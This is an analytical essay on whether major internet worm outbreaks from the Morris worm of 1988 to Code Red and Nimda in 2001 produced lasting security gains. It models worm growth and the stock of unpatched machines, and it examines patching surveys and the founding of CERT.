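# Did Historic Internet Worm Outbreaks Leave Networks Lastingly More Secure?

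## How worms spread, and what lasting improvement would look like

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. Between 1988 and 2017, a handful of worms disrupted large parts of the internet: the Morris worm in 1988, Code Red and Nimda in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, Sasser in 2004, Conficker from 2008 onwards, and WannaCry and NotPetya within weeks of each other in 2017. After each one, people spoke of a wake-up call, which implies that a network will be harder to attack once its owners have had a bad fright. The idea is similar to inoculation, in which a milder attack leaves its victims better protected against a later, worse one. It is newly relevant now that attackers have AI, because early AI-enabled attacks might harden networks against stronger ones later, though they might not.

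To judge whether the old worms left networks lastingly harder to attack, we need some understanding of how worms spread and a way to measure how hard a network is to attack.

### Worms, vulnerabilities and patches

The US standards agency NIST's handbook *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) distinguishes worms from viruses. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files and often does nothing until somebody opens one. A worm is self-contained and usually runs without any action by a user. Some worms travel by email, but most of the famous outbreaks came from network service worms, which get in through a flaw in a program that accepts connections from other machines, such as a web server.

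Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets an attacker do what the owner did not intend. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once it is installed. Owners who do not install it may even end up worse off after it is published. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) points out that attackers are more likely to write an attack once a flaw is public. In the case of Code Red, the security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001 and the first version of the worm appeared on 13 July, so owners had 25 days to act.

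Some of the reasons for delaying a patch are good ones. An organisation may need to test the patch with its other software or wait for a scheduled outage. In a regulated industry, the manufacturer may insist on certification first, and some software is so old that its vendor will never issue a patch. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review of why organisations do and don't install updates, adds short staffing, human error, bad experiences with faulty patches, and the belief that nobody will bother to exploit the flaw. An owner who can't patch can still switch off the vulnerable feature or use port filtering, which blocks network traffic addressed to a particular service. However, the flaw remains, and a filter protects the system only while it is in place.

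Once a worm is loose, there is little time to patch. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant put the time for a useful response at about seven hours for a worm like Code Red. They assume some 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine initially infecting 1.8 more per hour. In their model, a fixed bank of servers handing out patches has little effect on the outbreak. After seven hours 200,000 machines are infected, and the full cleanup takes about 25 hours. Passing the patch from machine to machine works far better and holds the peak to around a thousand infected machines. But both calculations assume that machines fetch and install the patch as soon as they can, and owners with outage windows and test schedules don't patch that quickly. In practice, the protected machines are mostly the ones whose owners patched before the outbreak.

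### How fast a worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, got the figure of 1.8 by fitting a simple growth model to the probes that one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, recorded on 19 July 2001. Take the vulnerable population, meaning the machines that the worm could infect at that time, and let a be the share of it that already has the worm. Let K be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the very start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. Later on, a share a of the vulnerable machines it hits will already have the worm, so it gains only K(1−a) per hour. Multiplying by the infected share gives

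da/dt = K·a(1−a)

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists have long used. Its solution is a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))), where T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Plotted against time, the solution is S-shaped. Growth is nearly exponential at first, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, or about 23 minutes when K is 1.8 per hour, and slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines.

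The model simplifies by assuming that every infected machine has the same K and tries addresses purely at random, that no owner patches or unplugs a machine during the outbreak, and that infected machines stay infected. It still fits the July data well.

K also conceals the one quantity in the model that defenders can do much about. For a worm that scans at random, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators*, write the growth rate out in full. In slightly different letters, K = r·V/A, where r is the number of addresses that an infected machine tries per hour, V is the number of vulnerable machines, and A is the number of addresses there are to try (2^32, or about 4.3 billion, on the internet of 2001). The Code Red simulation in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) has 358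 scans a minute and 360,000 vulnerable machines. Put those in and K comes out at 1.8 an hour. (The match is too exact to count as an independent check. Somebody presumably chose the scan rate to produce it.)

So halving V halves K. The doubling time rises from 23 minutes to 46, and a worm starting from a single machine takes about 13 hours to infect half of the vulnerable population, up from about 7. Code Red roughly confirms this. When it restarted on 1 August with the same code, K was about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% of the vulnerable machines were left.

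A smaller vulnerable population means fewer victims and a slower outbreak, but a still goes to 1 in the equation, so every unpatched machine is eventually infected. An attacker can also make up for the slowdown by scanning faster. Code Red made 358 scans a minute, or about six a second. Staniford and colleagues thought a well-written worm could easily exceed 100 a second. They simulated a worm at that speed with 300,000 vulnerable machines, and it spread in under an hour.

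In this model, unpatched machines gain protection similar to herd immunity only if infected machines are also cleaned. Suppose owners clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate c. An outbreak then grows if K is above c and dies out if K is below it. With K at 1.8, defenders would have to reach each infected machine within about 33 minutes on average, which is impractical. If only 2,000 vulnerable machines remained on the whole internet, K would be 0.01 and defenders would have about four days. Halving V would not lower K nearly enough, but a lasting cut by a factor of a hundred or more would give defenders a realistic chance of stopping an outbreak.

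### The stock of vulnerable machines

Keeping it there is the hard part, because V has an inflow as well as an outflow. People set up new machines with old software. They restore an unpatched version from a backup, or reset a device to a factory state that still has the hole in it; Souppaya and Scarfone give both as reasons to go on checking machines after patching them. Meanwhile owners patch, clean or retire other machines. Call the inflow of new vulnerable machines n, and let the removal rate μ be the share of the stock that leaves it in a given period. Then

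dV/dt = n − μV

The stock stops changing when inflow equals outflow, so V settles at n/μ, wherever it started.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the equation behaves. Suppose n is 1,000 machines a week and μ is 5% a week, so V settles at 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. A worm then alarms owners, who quickly patch enough machines to halve V to 10,000. If they then return to their old habits, half of the gain is gone after 14 weeks, and after a year V is back to within about 750 of 20,000.

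Suppose instead that owners double the removal rate to 10% a week. The resting level is now 1,000/0.10 = 10,000. If the scare has already brought V down to 10,000, it stays there. Without a scare, V still falls from 20,000 to that level within the year. Halving the inflow instead has the same final effect but takes longer.

| Weeks | One scare halves V, habits unchanged | No scare, μ doubled to 10% | No scare, n halved to 500 |
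|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 13 | 14,800 | 12,700 | 15,200 |
| 26 | 17,300 | 10,700 | 12,700 |
| 52 | 19,300 | 10,100 | 10,700 |

The scare's total effect is the shortfall below 20,000, summed over all the weeks until it vanishes. It comes to 200,000 machine-weeks, or ten weeks of ordinary exposure. That helps, particularly if a second worm arrives in week three, but it is far from permanent. The improvement from a higher μ lasts "for good" only while owners keep up the new rate. If they double μ for a year and then relax, the stock rises again, just as it did after the scare.

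Much real patching looks like the burst. Souppaya and Scarfone describe patching as often reactive, with organisations rushing to fix a severe flaw that attackers are already exploiting widely and leaving other flaws unpatched. Such rushes change V but not μ.

The equation can describe a single flaw or all serious flaws taken together. For a single flaw, n can drop almost to zero once the vendor ships the product with the fix built in, and V then gradually falls toward zero. When all serious flaws are counted, n includes every machine in which somebody discovers a new hole, and it never comes near zero. A worm can therefore die out because few machines still have the flaw it exploits, while the total number of vulnerable machines is as large as ever.

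The model's least realistic assumption is a constant removal rate μ. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The records cover flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be under attack. In 2025, 35% of the instances were still open 28 days after listing. If removal continued at that pace, about one in a thousand would be left after six months. Instead, Abbasi finds that the share still open levels off at 9%, or roughly 47 million instances. Diligent owners patch early, so neglected machines make up more and more of what remains, and the effective removal rate falls as a flaw ages. A worm scare may mostly hasten patching by people who would have done it soon anyway.

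### Three kinds of change

What defenders do after an outbreak can touch this stock in different places, and each kind of change needs its own evidence.

The quickest improvement is to remove the one flaw that the worm exploits. Owners patch, filter or retire the machines it could infect, which lowers V for that flaw. Showing that the removal lasted would take counts of machines with the same flaw years later, with newly arrived machines counted separately from those never fixed. Machines protected only by port filters also need a separate count, because they are open to attack as soon as the filter is removed or an infected laptop connects behind it. Even removing the flaw from every machine protects only against attacks that use it.

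Changes in products and defaults mainly affect n. A default is a setting a product comes with, and most users never change it, so a vendor who improves one protects even people who have never heard of the worm. Ollama, a popular program for running AI language models on one's own hardware, is a current example of how much defaults matter. It has no built-in password protection. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that the ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while the standard instructions for the official packaged version open it to the network. On a server with a public address and no firewall, following those instructions can put the program within reach of anyone on the internet. Evidence of a lasting change in this category would be a safer setting that is still in the current version years later and is present on a large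 share of the machines in use. The most important evidence would be a record of later, unrelated flaws in the same product doing less harm than they once would have. In the strict sense, a durable change is an improvement that still protects against new attacks years after the outbreak that prompted it.

Institutions and law can raise μ for many flaws at once, through response teams, budgets, deadlines and penalties. In December 2021, after a serious flaw was discovered in the widely used software component Log4j, CISA gave US federal agencies six days to investigate and patch. The Federal Trade Commission then warned companies that it would pursue those who failed to take reasonable steps. Nurse expects such orders to have had an effect but notes that there is little data on it. Such data is usually scarce, so the existence of a new agency or rule is not enough to show improvement. The British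 Cyber Essentials scheme, a set of five basic controls that some government contracts require, has been well publicised, but in 2024 awareness and adherence were both still below 30%. Lasting improvement would mean that organisations remove flaws unrelated to the worm faster, and still have the staff and money to do so after news coverage of the outbreak ends.

### Would it have happened anyway?

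All of that evidence together would show that security improved after an outbreak, but not that the outbreak caused the improvement. In the invented example, suppose the weekly removal rate was already rising from 5% to 8% before the worm appeared, because vendors were automating their updates. The stock would then have settled at 12,500 machines without the worm. If it fell from 20,000 to 10,000 instead, the outbreak would account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 machines removed from the stock.

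The share of machines that are vulnerable can fall for reasons other than alarmed owners patching them. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year, to February 2026, for exposed copies of Ollama. For one security fix, the share of copies running an older version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, but little of that fall came from patching. Across the five fixes they followed, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the outdated addresses were upgraded in place, while 30% to 65% disappeared. New addresses running later versions lowered the outdated share further, although between 882 and 1,796 addresses per fix were already out of date when they first appeared. A server that changes address counts as one departure and one arrival, so the true upgrade rate may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Crediting a warning or an outbreak with a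 decline therefore requires knowing how much of it came from upgrades, disappearances and new arrivals.

Patching also speeds up and slows down without worm outbreaks. In the records that Abbasi describes, organisations closed known-exploited flaws faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024, when 27% were still open at day 28. In 2025 patching slowed to its 2023 pace. No internet-wide worm outbreak caused either change. The median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days, while the workload grew from 68.7 million instances to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells security software, but the counts don't depend on that conclusion. If a famous worm had struck at the start of 2023, someone would surely have credited it with the improvement over the next two years and attributed the 2025 slowdown to fading memories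 of it.

No clean experiment is possible, because nobody can rerun 2003 without Slammer, but some kinds of evidence are better than others. If a trend was measured before the outbreak, a break in it is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of before and after. It also helps to compare organisations that the worm hit with similar ones that it missed. Documents from the time in which a vendor or a legislature gives its reasons for a decision can link a particular change to a particular worm, though people who want money for security have good reason to cite the latest disaster in support of plans they already had. An outbreak may also have only sped up a change that was coming anyway, in which case the benefit is real but limited to the months or years gained.

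The absence of further outbreaks is the weakest evidence of lasting improvement. Worms could have become rarer because networks grew stronger or because attackers moved to quieter methods. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2013 that much malware, once fast-spreading and easy to notice, already spread slowly and stayed hidden.

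## The Morris worm, 1988

At about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The network then linked some 60,000 computers, most of them used for research. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University whose own machines caught the worm, compiled a chronology from messages sent at the time. His paper *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), first presented in 1989, places the worm at Stanford by 9 p.m. and at Berkeley, Princeton, MIT and Utah before midnight. He found nothing in the code that would deliberately damage data, but also nothing that would stop the worm from spreading.

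The worm ran only on VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations with versions of Berkeley Unix, but it could get into them in several ways. It exploited flaws in two network services. Sendmail, the usual mail program on these systems, had a debugging option that let an outsider run commands. Fingerd, which answered requests for information about users, didn't check the length of what it received. The worm also guessed passwords, trying variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. Unix users could also list other machines as trusted and log in between them without a password, and the worm could spread through the same links.

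The debugging option was a known problem. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the MIT team's analysis of the worm, that several people had told Berkeley the option was on by default in one release of its Unix, but it was still on by default in the next release.

Morris's worm mostly found new targets by reading the names of likely neighbours from files on the machines it infected. This let it spread fast in 1988, when only about one possible address in 70,000 belonged to a computer and guessing addresses at random, as Code Red later did, would have been hopeless.

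People first noticed the load on their machines. The worm was designed to check for other copies of itself on the same machine, and when it found one, one of the two was supposed to quit. But that copy kept guessing passwords for a while before quitting, the check often failed on busy machines, and one copy in seven skipped it and never quit. Spafford thought the copies that never quit were probably the main cause of the overload. On the University of Utah's gateway machine, the queue of programs waiting to run reached 100, where fewer than ten was normal.

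### How many machines?

Nobody counted the infected machines. The usual figure of 6,000, or a tenth of the internet, comes from an interview two MIT officials gave a Boston television crew on the evening of 3 November. They said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call that infection rate "a pure guess" and say that some reporters explained how they had extrapolated from it, but many did not.

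*Computer Security* (1989), the official US review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, repeats the 6,000 figure but notes that other sites may not have had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It also cites a Harvard researcher who asked users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford put the infected share below 5%, which would be fewer than 3,000 machines. But a Stanford user reported that week that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If so, Stanford alone would account for a large part of the Harvard estimate. The evidence supports no figure much more precise than "a few thousand". In 2001, eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* still gave the 10% as fact.

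### Patches within days, for some

Nobody was in charge of the response, and many users did not know whom to tell. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first sendmail patch at 5:54 a.m. on 3 November, 13 hours after the worm's release. By that afternoon, Purdue had found that patched machines were being reinfected because the worm's other ways in were still open. A fingerd patch followed that evening, but it was corrupted in transit and Bostic had to post it again the next day. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere captured copies of the worm and translated its machine code into readable code. The MIT and Berkeley teams had both finished by 9 a.m. on 4 November.

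Frightened administrators were disconnecting their sites from the same network that carried the patches. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm. A mail relay on the route was down for most of the crisis, and the warning took more than a day to arrive. Eichin and Rochlis consider cutting off mail a serious mistake, because the worm could still spread in other ways and the instructions for stopping it were blocked. Even so, most sites were clean by the evening of 4 November.

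That speed depended on having programmers and source code available. GAO reported that, more than a month later, several vendors had apparently still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. Officials at one major vendor said that a single fix required about 12 different patches and could cost millions of dollars to distribute to thousands of users. Many of the people managing the machines were researchers who did it part-time.

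Even after the worm, the worst attack the internet had seen, some sites remained vulnerable through other known flaws. That November and December, intruders got into several sites through a hole in a file transfer program, for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Mitre, a research organisation, had installed the patch on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched its Berkeley systems and was waiting for another vendor to fix the rest.

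### CERT, Congress and the courts

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting to review the attack. Its record, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, mentions a quick response team with a common set of analysis tools. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, soon founded such a team, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. It later became the CERT Coordination Center.

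Accounts differ on what prompted DARPA to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). GAO dates the founding to mid-November, about two weeks after the worm. Spafford writes that DARPA acted because one of the file-transfer break-ins, on 29 November, came so soon after the worm. If he is right, the worm alone was not quite enough to prompt the founding. DARPA may also have decided before the break-in and carried out the decision afterwards.

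CERT began with five people in its coordination centre and over 100 outside specialists on call. It could make recommendations but had no authority to enforce them. GAO's only recommendation was for a stronger body, a federal group that would set security policy for the whole internet. The White House science office declined to follow it, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented.

The legal consequences were more definite. As of March 1989 nobody had charged Morris, and GAO was unsure that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covered what he had done, since mail was nominally an authorised way into a computer. In January 1990 a jury in Syracuse convicted him, the first jury conviction under the act, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991, ruling that using sendmail and fingerd for something unrelated to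 their purpose could count as unauthorised access, and that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to cause damage. The precedent lasted for decades, but it could protect computers only by deterring attackers.

### Father Christmas and WANK

Many space and physics laboratories used a separate network built on DECnet, Digital Equipment Corporation's own system, which Morris's worm could not infect. On 22 December 1988 somebody released a different worm on that network. Green and Sisson's *The "Father Christmas Worm"* (1989), a paper from NASA's side of the network, estimates that about 6,000 of the network's 12,000 machines received a copy. Very few ran it. Those that did either had a feature switched on that let other computers start programs on them or accepted a well-known default password.

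Records in Switzerland, where the worm started, identified 79 machines that had run it. When NASA's security team checked several days later, more than three-quarters still had the feature switched on. Switching it off required no new software, but managers had left it on because it was useful for sharing printers and other equipment. NASA then offered them alternatives. The experience helped somewhat elsewhere. When a near-copy of the worm reached Digital's internal network in January, a system manager isolated the infected machine before the worm could spread.

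In October 1989 a third worm, WANK ("Worms Against Nuclear Killers"), hit NASA's network. CERT/CC (1989) described it as very similar to the Father Christmas worm. It relied on poor passwords, including ones identical to the account name. Among other countermeasures, CERT suggested removing the remote-start feature that NASA had told people to disable ten months earlier.

The Energy Department's new response team, CIAC, counted 60 to 70 infected systems after four days in *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989). By 30 October a modified version had attacked more than 60 sites, according to CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989). So within a year of the Father Christmas worm, the same network had another infection of roughly the same size. This is better evidence about whether security improvements last than the gap between Morris and WANK,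 because these managers had already experienced a worm on their own systems.

The response, however, had changed a good deal since the year before, when similar work had depended on personal contacts. NASA's network control knew whom to call. CERT heard about WANK on 16 October, and its advisory included an analysis that a Livermore engineer had written that day, with a small program to block the worm.

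### Mail software, passwords and firewalls

The worm prompted people to look for similar mistakes. Within months they had found at least two long-standing flaws of the fingerd type, known as buffer overruns, in other Berkeley programs. But programmers kept writing new ones. Fifteen years after the worm, Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, found at least 200 reports of buffer overruns in CERT's database, despite at least 80 research papers on how to prevent them. Sendmail had 50 reports of various problems, including two from 2003 that were both buffer overruns. Some of Sendmail's reports must come from people looking harder, but they suggest that the worm had not led to the program being made safe.

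Password storage improved more. The worm could test its guesses quietly because Unix kept encrypted passwords in a file that any user could read. Spafford recommended moving them to a "shadow" file open only to administrators, and Unix systems now do this routinely. Some versions did so before he wrote, so the worm at most sped up the change. Users kept choosing weak passwords, though. Furnell and Spafford found eight words from the worm's list among the 50 most common weak passwords of 2018. After the worm, users deleted their lists of trusted computers, but Orman notes that Linux systems in 2003 still came with the same remote-login commands and files.

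Little or none of the early work on firewalls was a direct response to the Morris worm, according to Orman's history of them. Firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's machines and the outside, are the obvious candidate for a lasting benefit because hardly any existed in 1988 and almost every site had one by 2003. But the Defense Department had already planned a filtering mail gateway for its own network before the worm. That gateway would have let the worm's sendmail attack through, because it was designed to admit only mail. The worm did not affect Digital and made little impression there, and Brian Reid built the company's firewall after seeing the damage from break-ins in 1986. By 1995 attacks on any ordinary Unix machine connected to the internet were so constant that organisations needed firewalls whether or not they remembered the worm.

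Firewalls would still have hampered a worm like Morris's, because a newly infected machine had to connect back to the one that infected it. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the firewall researcher Steven Bellovin says that personal firewalls and address translation, which lets many machines share one public address, have made it harder for worms to scan. Address translation spread largely because of how organisations managed scarce addresses, but it also protected many machines whose owners had never thought about worms.

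### Spafford's verdict

Spafford doubted from the start that the worm would lastingly improve security. In 1989 he expected more attention to security "for at least a short while" and thought it possible that nothing significant would change. He also predicted that programmers would introduce new flaws like the one in fingerd as memories of the incident faded. He later titled a paper on the worm *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

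*Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), his post for CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, lists many unlearned lessons. Organisations still let intruders move easily from one machine to the next, because asking users to log in again is inconvenient. They give programs and accounts more power than they need, and hide break-ins from one another. Programmers still write in C and C++, which make buffer overruns easy, and universities still teach these languages first. Fewer kinds of operating system are in use than in 1988, so one attack works on more machines. He and Furnell blame much of this on sunk costs, since replacing a flawed system also means replacing the data formats, training and other software that go with it.

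This is an expert's judgement, and a pretty convincing one, but it's not a measurement. Spafford says the field lacks useful metrics for measuring its progress. He also grants that the worm had large effects and "seeded significant changes" in law enforcement and defence funding.

The best case against his pessimism is that the worm turned incident response into a profession. In 1988 programmers did it as a favour to their friends, but by the end of 1989 CERT and CIAC employed staff to do it. The Software Engineering Institute's *1989 CERT Advisories* covers password, Sun and Digital flaws as well as WANK, so the work already extended well beyond the flaws that Morris had used. Other break-ins were also adding to the need for such a body, and something like CERT would probably have appeared within a few years, but the worm strongly influenced its timing and form. Orman, who thinks nobody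 heeded the worm as a wake-up call, still describes CERT in 2003 as a trusted source on flaws and fixes. She complains that it could only document what vendors did and had no power over how they wrote software. CERT also could not make owners install the patches it publicised, which mattered a great deal when network worms returned in 2001.

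## Code Red, Nimda and Slapper, 2001 to 2002: how many owners patched

By 2001 most owners could download a patch within days of hearing about a flaw, but hardly anybody had measured how many did. Researchers could measure this when three worms spread within fourteen months.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through a buffer overrun, the same type of mistake the Morris worm had exploited in fingerd. eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, followed the outbreak by monitoring a mostly empty block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses. They counted a machine as infected once it had sent web requests to two addresses where no computer existed, because a machine that does this is probably scanning at random.

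The first version of Code Red, seen from 12 July 2001, had a bug. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly hit machines that were already infected. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, peaking at more than 2,000 a minute. At midnight it stopped spreading, as designed, and began flooding the White House website with traffic.

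Owners had had 23 days to install the patch. The worm existed only in memory, so restarting an infected machine removed it, but the machine could catch it again once it was back online. On 19 July some machines caught it while their owners were installing the patch.

Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users didn't know they had a web server. The number of active infected machines rose sharply at around 8 a.m. local time and fell as people went home, whereas a dedicated web server stays on all night. Most of the machines whose type they could identify were on home or small-business connections. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft, which changed its security policy the following year.

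### A warning with a date on it

The worm was programmed to start spreading again on 1 August. CERT/CC (2001) warned that the worm would probably compromise nearly all vulnerable systems by the next day. Officials and companies issued a joint appeal on 30 July, in Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001). Owners therefore knew about the flaw, the patch and the date of the next attack.

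Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the July addresses at random and checked whether their servers had the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage, and reached 32%. After the worm returned, the share rose to 64%.

Moore and colleagues had the daily figures and describe a clear change after 1 August, so there probably was a burst of patching. Its size is less certain. On 14 August the patched share ranged from 66% in the United Kingdom to 13% in China, and of the ten countries with the most infected machines, only the UK was above 64%. The average for the ten, weighted by their July infections, was about 48%. If patching had continued at 1.5 percentage points a day, the figure would have been 53%. The 64% therefore probably dates from later in the month, and the country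 figures alone would not show that the worm's return sped up patching.

Estimates of how many machines were still vulnerable on 1 August also disagree. The worm's slower growth that day implied that the number was a little under 40% of July's. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight, 77% of July's total, and their survey suggests that 68% were still unpatched. Some internet providers were temporarily blocking web traffic to and from their customers, which would have slowed the worm and may explain part of the gap. The survey deserves the most weight because it tested servers directly.

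The percentages cover only servers that answered, though, and many did not. Practically every probe of an AOL address failed. At home.com, the broadband provider with the most infected machines, 38% of probes failed, 44% found an unpatched server and 5% found a patched one. Some of the machines that didn't answer were behind filters, and others had been switched off or had moved to a new address. Address changes badly distort the totals. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

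They attribute the differences between countries to poor communication with people who don't speak English. This fits Korea (20%) and Taiwan (15%), but English-speaking Australia, at 37%, was behind Germany and the Netherlands. Who ran the machine seems to have mattered at least as much. By 14 August, 81% of the infected machines at .edu addresses, mostly American universities, had the patch, against 56% at .com addresses.

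International Information Programs, a US State Department news service, gave a more favorable figure in August, reporting that a million users had downloaded the patch. That was nearly three times the number of machines infected on 19 July, but many of the infected machines still didn't have it.

### How Netcraft got 2%

The British company Netcraft, which surveys web servers every month, found a much greater improvement. Netcraft (2001) reported that the share of tested IIS sites vulnerable to Code Red fell from 34.7% in July to 2% in August. Other weaknesses became rarer too. For example, the share of sites that revealed the location of files on the server fell from 23% to 6%, and the share with another serious buffer overrun fell from 10% to 2.6%. Netcraft credited the worm and Microsoft's first cumulative patch for IIS, which fixed many old flaws at once.

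Ward, in the trade press article *Code Red*, wrote that only 2% of "those same servers" were still vulnerable in August, but they were different servers. Netcraft's figures covered sites with encrypted connections, mostly shops and other businesses, that were taking its security test for the first time that month.

The samples were also small. Netcraft said they were typically a few hundred sites a month, but the percentages imply fewer. June's are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 sites, while July's fit 170 sites and August's about 156. The fall from 34.7% to 2% would then be from 59 sites to three. That is much too large to be chance, but smaller changes in these figures mean little.

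Moore's 64% and Netcraft's 2% can both be right. Moore and colleagues sampled only machines that still had the flaw on 19 July, while about two-thirds of Netcraft's July sites were already safe. If the remaining third had patched at the rate of Moore's machines, about 12% of Netcraft's sites would still have been vulnerable in August. Differences between the owners probably explain the rest of the gap. A business that takes payments online and has just ordered a security test is much more likely to have installed a well-known patch than an office worker who doesn't know their computer is running a web server.

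Some vulnerable sites also left the internet. Middleton (2001), in *80,000 Microsoft IIS servers "disappear" from the Internet*, reported Netcraft's finding that some 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 addresses had vanished. About 2,000 of those addresses now had a competing web server. The owners of most of the others seemed to have taken their sites down or filtered the port, according to the survey text quoted by Smith (2001) in *netcraft web server survey september*. These changes reduced the vulnerable population, though filters can be removed later.

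By October one could see which of the gains had held. The figures below come from surveys that Netcraft's Mike Prettejohn sent out, the last of which was the *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001).

| Share of newly tested IIS sites with | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red flaw | 34.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Printer-related buffer overrun | 10.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
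| Flaws in decoding web addresses | 32.9% | 16.7% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
| Administration pages open to outsiders | 11.8% | 10.3% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Sample pages and scripts left in place | 14.1% | 16.7% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| A backdoor left by an earlier worm | 10.0% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 11.1% |

The programming errors stayed rare, at least for these few months. Open administration pages and leftover samples, which owners must fix by changing the server's configuration, became more common again. September's column seems to cover only 35 sites, so Netcraft had little evidence for its statement that month that vulnerable sites were "starting to rise again". October's rise in open administration pages is harder to dismiss. The pattern makes sense if most owners installed one convenient package and did nothing else.

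Software that no worm had attacked offers a rough comparison. Netcraft (2001) had warned in November 2000 that some Java shopping and banking sites gave customers predictable session numbers, which let one customer take over another's session. A year later, well over a thousand sites still did. But the owners of these sites also had no single patch to install, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a worm scare from the effect of an easy fix.

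### Nimda tests the clean-up

On 18 September 2001, seven weeks after Code Red's return, a worm called Nimda attacked the same web server software, Microsoft's IIS. Nimda did not use the Code Red flaw, so fixing that flaw alone gave no direct protection. But CERT/CC (2001) noted that the existing cumulative patch fixed every IIS flaw Nimda did use. Owners who had installed the full patch because of Code Red were therefore already protected against attacks through those flaws.

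Not enough owners had. In Netcraft's August sample, one site in six still had the address-decoding flaws through which Nimda got in.

Code Red II left some servers vulnerable to Nimda even after their owners had patched them. Released on 4 August, it was unrelated to Code Red but exploited the same flaw, and it installed a backdoor that gave outsiders full control. Installing the patch afterwards closed the flaw but left the backdoor open, and Nimda scanned for that backdoor. SANS (2001), a security training organisation, told administrators to search for it by hand, citing Netcraft's finding that many patched servers still had it.

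Nimda could also spread in ways that patching IIS did not block. It emailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, and on computers with older versions of Internet Explorer, previewing the message was enough to run it. It also added code to the pages of infected websites to infect visitors, and copied itself to shared folders. Within days, the security company Trend Micro put the number of infected machines at some 180,000, according to eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*. That is about half of Code Red's July total, but the two counts used different methods, and Nimda could infect ordinary PCs that Code Red could not.

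If the Code Red clean-up had protected people against Nimda, the countries that patched well should have had a smaller share of the second outbreak than of the first. A crude check is possible with the breakdown SANS published of more than 86,000 addresses that volunteers' logs showed scanning for web servers on 18 September.

| Country | Share of Code Red hosts, 19 July | Patched by 14 August | Share of scanning addresses, 18 September |
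|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 66% | 3.2% |
| United States | 43.9% | 60% | 43.0% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 58% | 3.8% |
| Germany | 3.3% | 56% | 4.2% |
| Netherlands | 2.2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| Japan | 2.3% | 39% | 1.6% |
| Australia | 2.4% | 37% | 2.1% |
| Korea | 10.6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Taiwan | 4.2% | 15% | 1.6% |
| China | 5.1% | 13% | 9.0% |

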